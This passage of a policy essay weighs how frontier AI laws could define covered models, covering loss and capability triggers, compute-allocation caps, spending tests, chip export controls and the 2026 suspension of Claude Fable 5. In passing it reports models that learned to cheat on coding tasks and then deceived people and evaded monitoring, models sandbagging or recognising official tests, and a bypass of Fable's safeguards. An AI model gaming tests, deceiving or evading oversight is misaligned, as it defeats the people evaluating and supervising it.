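GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of the progress made in that period.

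Kaplan also warns that developers can change their loss figures by altering how they train or test a model. A developer trying to stay within a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

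Honest developers can get different figures too, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to −90 for each of two models. If one developer's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 120, the losses are 0.9 and 0.75, although the models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Across 19 models, *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that this effect could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of the problem. But testers would also have to agree on how much text to give a model at once, because *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) finds that input length affects the result.

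The third objection is that a limit would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring, as the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) notes in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* ("Why can't pretraining loss guard against misalignment from reinforcement learning?").

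Larsen and his co-authors still think a loss limit would be better than none if a reasonable third party judged compliance and developers could amend the limit over time. But they suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it ended.

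A trigger based on loss is as technology-specific as one based on compute, because it depends on developers training models to predict the next token. If they began training models to fill in gaps or to predict several tokens at once, it would be unclear what to measure or how to compare the results with older ones.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger names what a model can do, whatever method produced it. It would cover a small model distilled from a larger one, a model whose skill comes from reinforcement learning, and a model built by a method nobody has thought of yet. In this sense it is the most technology-neutral way to define a frontier model, but finding out what a model can do is difficult.

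The most direct way to apply a capability trigger is to test for the dangerous skill. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Testers then compare the two groups' success rates. Some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards. A law could do the same, but it would have to define how much help is too much. If two of 40 people succeed alone and eight of 40 succeed with the model, the model appears to quadruple the success rate, but chance could explain part of the difference in groups this small.

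An index combines many tests into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. All benchmarks share one scale, so testers can replace an old benchmark without restarting the index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

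A legal threshold on such an index would need more precision than the index has. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158, and GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a margin from about 149 to 157. A threshold of 153 would cover Gemini 3 Pro and exempt GPT-5.2 without good evidence that they differ. A single score can also hide differences in the skill that matters to a law. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A law concerned with cyberattacks might have reason to treat Fable as the more capable model.

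METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that rate continues, the horizon after t months will be

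27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

That gives about 270 hours after a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Every leading model could exceed a threshold by the time the law takes effect, even if the threshold looked remote when legislators started drafting.

The measurement also becomes harder as models improve. To know that a task takes 270 hours, METR would need skilled people to spend weeks on it or rely on an estimate. Time horizons work best for tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a model with a very long time horizon may still be poor at work that requires judgment.

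Individual tests become outdated even faster than the scales built from them. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, when researchers published it in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A law written in 2020 with 80% on MMLU as its trigger would have singled out the leading models for a while, then covered ordinary ones, without helping regulators identify which were more dangerous.

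Every test of this kind could become less reliable because models can now improve their answers by using more computing while they work on a problem. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving well beyond the amount of computing they used per task in training, and he expects this to make tests of dangerous abilities much harder. A regulator that spends $100 on each attempt may find a model harmless even though an attacker who spends $10,000 could use it to do harm. The law would have to set a testing budget, which would become outdated as computing became cheaper.

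Developers could cheat by training a model to do badly on the official tests. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, and Pachocki expects models to get better at this. Outside evaluators need deep access to guard against either problem, and the developer may control what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers.

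Anthropic already applies a related trigger to itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's safety policy has a threshold, which is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it. Including expected progress lets the trigger work before the measurement is certain, but in a statute it would make the trigger depend heavily on the developer's own forecast.

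The most neutral trigger would be risk itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider a rule under which independent assessors would check that a company's risk of causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe stayed below a limit such as 1% each month. They regard a well-run version as ideal but admit that risk assessment is subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it. A limit of 1% a month would also allow a risk of up to about 11% a year.

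Lawmakers could keep a capability trigger from becoming outdated by naming the capability in the statute and leaving the tests to a regulator, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention separates its general ban on chemical weapons from its lists of specific chemicals. Someone would still have to pay for new tests every few months.

### What the chips are doing

Another approach limits an activity, such as research that makes AI more capable, rather than any particular model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to such research. In its example, the share for research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly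 improves itself, by a year.

The cap needs a definition of the research it restricts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any computing that makes AI more capable, even if the work also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training itself and using AI models to help with any of these. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. For example, building better tests to catch a model that cheats on programming tasks improves safety, but the work would count towards the cap because the company can also use the tests to train a model to program better.

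Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a good definition. Restricting the listed activities should slow progress substantially, the restriction should still work if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but they prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their computing power for safety research and serving customers. Where the line is unclear, they would rather restrict harmless work than leave capability research unrestricted.

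Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The obvious ways to cheat are to mislabel capabilities research as safety work or to run it on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when a company is trying to deceive. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

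Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI needs verified reports of how companies allocate their compute, because a company could otherwise break the rules on chips that nobody monitors. That makes the reports useful even if lawmakers never agree on a cap.

A cap on a share of computing also weakens as companies buy more chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a company's total capacity grew that fast, 15% of it would equal 64% of the original amount after about 19 months. Better algorithms would shorten that time by getting more from each chip. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computing as negligible, but this would no longer be safe if AI researchers began making large advances through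 reasoning, with few experiments.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid relying on the definition. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they published, with limited exceptions. An auditor would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would have little reason to publish research that helped its rivals.

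Regulators could also restrict which models a company uses for its research. Under a nine-month lag, for example, the company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. A date is much easier to check than a capability, although the rule would have to specify whether an updated model counts as a new one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the lag would have more effect later.

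### The company as the trigger

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal by Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, to regulate the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. They suggested that a law could apply to any company that spends more than a high threshold, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development each year. Financial supervisors similarly examine a bank as a whole rather than license each loan.

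A spending trigger suits risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of a company's research methods or staff giving an unreleased model too much control over the company's computers. It also depends less on how models are trained. Anthropic would remain covered if it stopped training models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and so would a company that moved its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Unlike the revenue test in California's SB 53, a spending trigger would also cover a start-up that spends heavily on research before it sells anything.

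The main objection is that companies that spend little can still produce dangerous models. A small company could distil a leading model, or remove the safeguards from one that anyone can download, for far less than $1 billion. As training methods improve, a company trigger would also miss more of the developers it should cover. This would probably happen more slowly than with a compute threshold, because the leading developers need large budgets to stay ahead.

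A trigger based on AI research spending can also be over-inclusive. A car maker might spend $1 billion a year on driving software without ever building a general-purpose model, so the law would have to define which AI research counts. That would bring back some of the difficulty of defining a frontier model. Companies could try to stay below the threshold by splitting research among subsidiaries or describing it as product development. Rules that add affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 does for revenue, would address the splitting. Auditors already examine research spending for tax purposes, which would help with the mislabeling.

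A law can combine a company test with a model test by covering developers that meet both or developers that meet either. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both, so a developer that fails one test escapes them. A law that required only one of the two would also cover rich companies with efficient models and small companies with very large models. It would still miss a small company with an efficient and dangerous model, which only a capability test could identify.

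## The arguments for naming the technology in frontier AI law, and against

Covering developers based on training compute, capability or company spending alone would miss some of those that worry lawmakers. Some critics conclude that frontier AI law should name no technology, because any named target will soon be out of date. Supporters of specific rules reply that general law applies too late and leaves developers unsure what it requires. Each side also accuses the other of leaving important decisions to the wrong people.

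### Does technology outrun amendment?

The obsolescence argument combines three claims: that a rule tied to a technology protects people only while that technology causes the harm, that technology changes faster than lawmakers can amend the rule, and that a neutral rule would avoid the problem.

The laser protocol shows that a named technology can remain the source of a harm for decades, but armies had little reason to look for another way to blind people. AI developers are always looking for cheaper ways to train capable models, so a law that names a method or an amount of compute can stop covering some capable models even if nobody tries to evade it.

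How fast a rule can change depends on who has the power to change it. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise American export controls on AI chips without a vote in Congress. On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require a licence to sell China any chip that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The performance score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

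Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. About a month later, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so the lower data rate was enough to exempt the A800.

BIS revised the rule on 17 October 2023. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the revision dropped the limit on data exchange and added one on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lighter procedure covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

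BIS said the density limit would "preempt future workarounds". Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) read the revision as a warning to chip designers not to bother making cut-down chips for China, because the rules would catch up. Within a month, reports described a new Nvidia chip for China, the H20. It scored 2,368 and had an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of

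2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's score was just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so it needed no licence of either kind. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the chip would need one. It reversed course three months later, and that December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a more powerful chip.

Chinese companies could also get around the 2023 rule without a new chip. They could not buy the best processors, but they could rent time on them in another country. CSET expected officials to address this within about a year, but they took three years. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a temporary rule to limit remote access, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule increases scrutiny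 of sales to third-party data centres and requires licences for five more countries.

| Rule | Way round it | Time until it appeared | Time until officials acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: performance and data exchange | A800, with slower data exchange | About 1 month | 12 months |
| October 2023: performance and density | H20, just under the limits | About 1 month | 18 months |
| October 2023: who buys the chip | Renting chips abroad | Open from the start | 37 months |

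A year is fast for a legal revision, and far faster than Congress managed with old email. But at the rate METR reported, the length of task that AI models can complete grows about tenfold in 12 months. The claim that technology changes faster than the law can be amended therefore holds even for an agency that can act alone.

But a chip designed to fit under a limit may be what regulators wanted. The H20 had about 15% of the performance score of the H800, the cut-down chip Nvidia sold in China until the 2023 revision, so the new rule still denied Chinese developers a lot of computing power. The more serious problem was that BIS had chosen its limits with training in mind. The H20 had faster memory than the H800, which made it good at running trained models. That mattered more once developers turned to reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which both involve running models extensively.

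Neutral rules can also age badly. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) warns against "sticky" statutes, citing a California furniture rule that led manufacturers across America to use flame retardants, some of them potentially toxic. The rule required furniture foam to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds but did not name any chemical, and it lasted almost 40 years.

Dickinson and Frazier also argued that many more models than lawmakers intended would soon pass the compute thresholds. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that several leading models had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, which meant the thresholds covered too few models rather than too many. The thresholds did become outdated quickly, as Dickinson and Frazier expected, but critics may correctly predict that a rule will fail without knowing how.

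### Does general law act too late?

The main argument for technology-specific rules is that some harms from frontier AI would be irreversible and courts mostly act after harm has happened, so lawmakers must name the dangerous systems and control them in advance.

Sceptics first question the danger. The American Enterprise Institute's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) calls the possibility that AI will kill people tiny and "grossly hyped". It argues that laws which delay AI would probably cause more deaths than they prevent, because they would also delay medical advances. That is possible, but nobody knows how many people would die because of a delay or how much it would reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose a precaution delays a model by a month, which leads to 10,000 deaths, and cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in 100,000.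 The precaution would also save 10,000 lives in expectation, so a small change in the estimated risk would determine whether the delay was justified.

Dickinson argues from history that people panicked about printing, novels, comic books and lifts, and that legislatures responded with laws that look foolish now. When lifts were new, many states barred anyone under 18 from operating one that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But the same generation of laws required safety clutches and automatic doors, which lifts still have. A falling lift also killed only a few people at a time, so engineers and courts could learn from each accident, whereas they might not get a chance to apply the lessons of an engineered pandemic.

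The threat of damages can deter harm before it happens, but only weakly when a company could not pay them. A better reply is that a general duty can apply before any harm occurs. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers, without naming any machine, to protect workers and the public from risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer can break this duty without injuring anyone, and an inspector can stop a dangerous activity immediately.

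So lawmakers don't need to name a technology to prevent harm, but Britain doesn't rely on the 1974 act alone for nuclear power. Operators also need a site licence to run a reactor, because inspectors who visited only after a complaint might arrive too late. A general duty requires every company to be careful, but regulators also need to know which few companies to examine before anything goes wrong. This is a good argument for naming frontier AI in the part of a law that sets out who must notify the regulator, but a weaker one for specifying which safety measures developers must take.

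### How certain is a bright line?

Supporters of specific rules also argue that companies can plan around a clear limit and that regulators can check it. Some evidence comes from Montana, where the daytime speed limit from 1995 to 1998 was whatever was "reasonable and prudent". After police stopped a man driving at 85 miles an hour, the state's lawyers could not tell the court what speed would have been legal. Montana's Supreme Court struck the rule down as too vague, and the legislature restored a numerical limit.

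Naming a technology does not always give this certainty, because the clarity of a compute threshold comes from its number rather than from the word "AI". A Colorado law covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. AEI challenges readers to show why that excludes an ordinary light switch. This is a little unfair, since a switch hardly infers anything, but it is unclear whether the definition covers much ordinary software.

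Even a numerical threshold can be hard to check. CSET points out that factories making chips for other companies cannot screen those companies' designs for performance and density, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. In 2023 BIS added a cruder warning sign, which requires a factory to investigate if a design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

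The usual objection to bright lines is that companies can design around them, as Nvidia did. Lawmakers can respond by adding a rule against avoidance. According to Mondaq, the 2023 controls created a "gray zone" for chips that fell below the density threshold but still defeated the rule's purpose, and their makers might have to notify the government first. Such a rule makes evasion harder but gives up some of the certainty that justified the line, because a chip can meet the numerical limits and still create obligations for its maker. For frontier AI, that tradeoff seems worthwhile if the only extra duty is to notify a regulator. It would be much harder to justify if a developer below the line could face heavy fines without warning.

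### Who decides?

Somebody has to decide what vague terms such as "reasonable" or "appropriate" require. Supporters of specific rules think elected legislators should decide, because courts, agencies and standards bodies answer less directly to voters. Under the AI Act, for example, standards bodies are working out the details of the high-risk duties.

Dickinson argues the opposite, that lawmakers should rely on general law by default and let innovation proceed until it causes harm. In his view, legislators cannot know how a new technology will develop, and the companies with most at stake will shape any law about it. Agencies are slow to write and change rules because of required layers of analysis and the threat of lawsuits. Courts, by contrast, decide actual disputes, where the facts are known and each side can challenge the other's evidence.

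His best examples show how little the law sometimes needs to change. In 1983 a Georgia court allowed a garage to recover for libel after a telephone directory changed its slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear", although nobody had meant to insult the garage. A company whose chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime could be liable in the same way if the company's carelessness led to the falsehood. A claim also need not fail because the software is opaque. A federal judge let lawsuits over suddenly accelerating Toyotas continue although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise bug.

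The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Dickinson's main example of a bad technology law, fits his theory less well. Congress passed the act in 1986 against hackers who broke into government and financial computers, and in 1996 extended it to nearly every computer connected to the internet. The act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once office computers were common, that phrase could be read to make it a crime for an employee to check private email against company policy. The Supreme Court rejected this reading only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons.

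Dickinson blames lawmakers for legislating about a new technology, but the act caused trouble because its wording was broad and its enforcers had wide discretion. Any general law can have the same problems. The courts he trusts also disagreed about the phrase for decades. The Cato Institute, which also prefers general law, concedes that agencies may interpret it too aggressively and hold back useful AI.

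Some scholars would rather write laws that adjust automatically. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators pass rules now but have them take effect only if AI reaches a given capability or causes a given harm. Duties could also increase as models become more powerful. Legislators would not have to predict how AI will develop, and developers would know in advance what the law would require in each case. Several laboratories have already promised specific safeguards if their models gain certain abilities, but Skladany objects that these promises do not bind every company and carry no penalties.

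Dickinson's doubts about foresight apply to this plan too, because legislators would have to imagine each harm and choose a way to measure it. Skladany suggests that some duties could begin when a model reaches a set score on a benchmark, but a benchmark can become outdated within a few years, as MMLU did.

The EU has tried a more modest kind of adaptation, periodic review of its laws. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, examined eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024. Reviews typically come every three or five years, and six of the laws leave the reviews largely to discretion. Only the European Commission can start a revision. He proposes keeping liability and fundamental rights in the main law, moving technical thresholds into rules that officials can change quickly, and letting national authorities and technical bodies force a review when set conditions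 arise.

Dickinson and Frazier accept some adaptive tools as a second-best option. These include sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, and sunrise clauses, which delay a law until regulators can enforce it. Dickinson and Frazier would also require a review of whether the law worked. Sunset clauses work well for removing obsolete rules, but they also help anyone who wants a rule gone, as the expiry of the balloon declaration helped the powers that wanted airships.

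The two sides disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Courts can work out liability for libel or car crashes case by case, and Dickinson argues persuasively that legislatures should usually let them. His approach suits catastrophic risks much less well, and even he and Frazier allow narrow, temporary statutes where a risk is truly new and affects a whole system.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models

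A general law can have far-reaching effects on frontier AI, as the American government showed on 12 June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

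An American official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but never one this broad.

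If that reading is right, a law that Congress passed four years before ChatGPT covered a frontier model without amendment, whatever its training compute. No threshold in AI law has applied as broadly or as quickly. The power was tied to a purpose, preventing the spread of weapons, so it could cover technology that Congress had not foreseen.

The same breadth meant that Anthropic could not have predicted the order. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It had an interest in saying so, and without published reasons, outsiders could not judge who was right.

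According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had meanwhile received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Neither company had a published standard to follow when designing its next model.

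Some observers suspected a political motive, because the government had been in dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and had declared the company a supply chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Nobody has proved a political motive, but it is hard to rule out when the government can use a broad power and keep its reasons secret. Dickinson likewise warns about officials who enforce broad laws selectively.

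Neutral wording was only part of the problem. Congress could keep a broad test, such as a serious risk to national security, and still require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. Anthropic asked for something similar, since it believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. The administration has since moved towards regular review of new models without making the process more open. It reportedly completed a framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

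### Combining the two kinds of rule

Many proposals for frontier AI combine a specific trigger with a general duty and a list of detailed requirements that officials can revise. Suppose a law requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to keep the risk of severe harm acceptably low, and a regulator publishes the tests it currently accepts as evidence. When a better test for biological risk appears, the regulator changes the list and the duty stays the same. Developers get some certainty, and the tests, which are the part of the rules most likely to become outdated, are also the easiest to replace.

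*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argued that the duties should start general and become more specific over time. Regulators and developers still understood the risks poorly, and safety practices were new, so detailed rules might require the wrong measures or encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality. It recommended that lawmakers first impose broad principles, that regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and that governments quickly build up expertise. As good practice became clear, regulators could turn it into specific rules.

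The plan suits a young technology, but it demands the most from regulators at the start, before they have learned much about it. A regulator without enough experts would have to accept each developer's account of what "safe" means. The plan also assumes that the methods for training and testing models will settle. If they keep changing as quickly as they do now, detailed rules may never last long enough to be worth writing.

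A combined law has a more serious weakness in its trigger, because the general duty applies only to developers that the trigger covers. If a new training method lets a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the law's compute threshold is still set above that, the company does not owe the duty and the regulator's up-to-date list of tests does not apply to it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this because its ban does not depend on its lists. A frontier AI law could work the same way. Every developer would have a duty not to release a model that it knows, or should know, creates a risk of catastrophe. Compute or spending thresholds would determine only who must notify the regulator, publish plans and admit inspectors. An outdated threshold would weaken supervision without making dangerous conduct legal.

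Lawmakers could also use several triggers, but the way they join them makes a large difference. Suppose a compute test misses 30% of the developers that should be covered and a spending test misses 20%, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. A law that requires developers to meet both tests covers

0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

of them. A law that requires either test misses only

0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

In practice the errors would overlap, so a power like the EU's to designate models below the threshold would still be valuable.

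A basic duty on every developer would bring back some of the uncertainty that the thresholds were meant to remove. A university laboratory might not know whether it had done enough. Lawmakers could limit the problem by treating a developer as compliant if its model is clearly weaker than models already in wide use, and by requiring the regulator to give written reasons before it blocks a release. The laboratory would then need to compare its model with public ones, which takes much less work than assessing every possible catastrophe. But the comparison would have to account for any safeguards the laboratory had removed, since a weaker model without safeguards can be more dangerous than a stronger one that has them.
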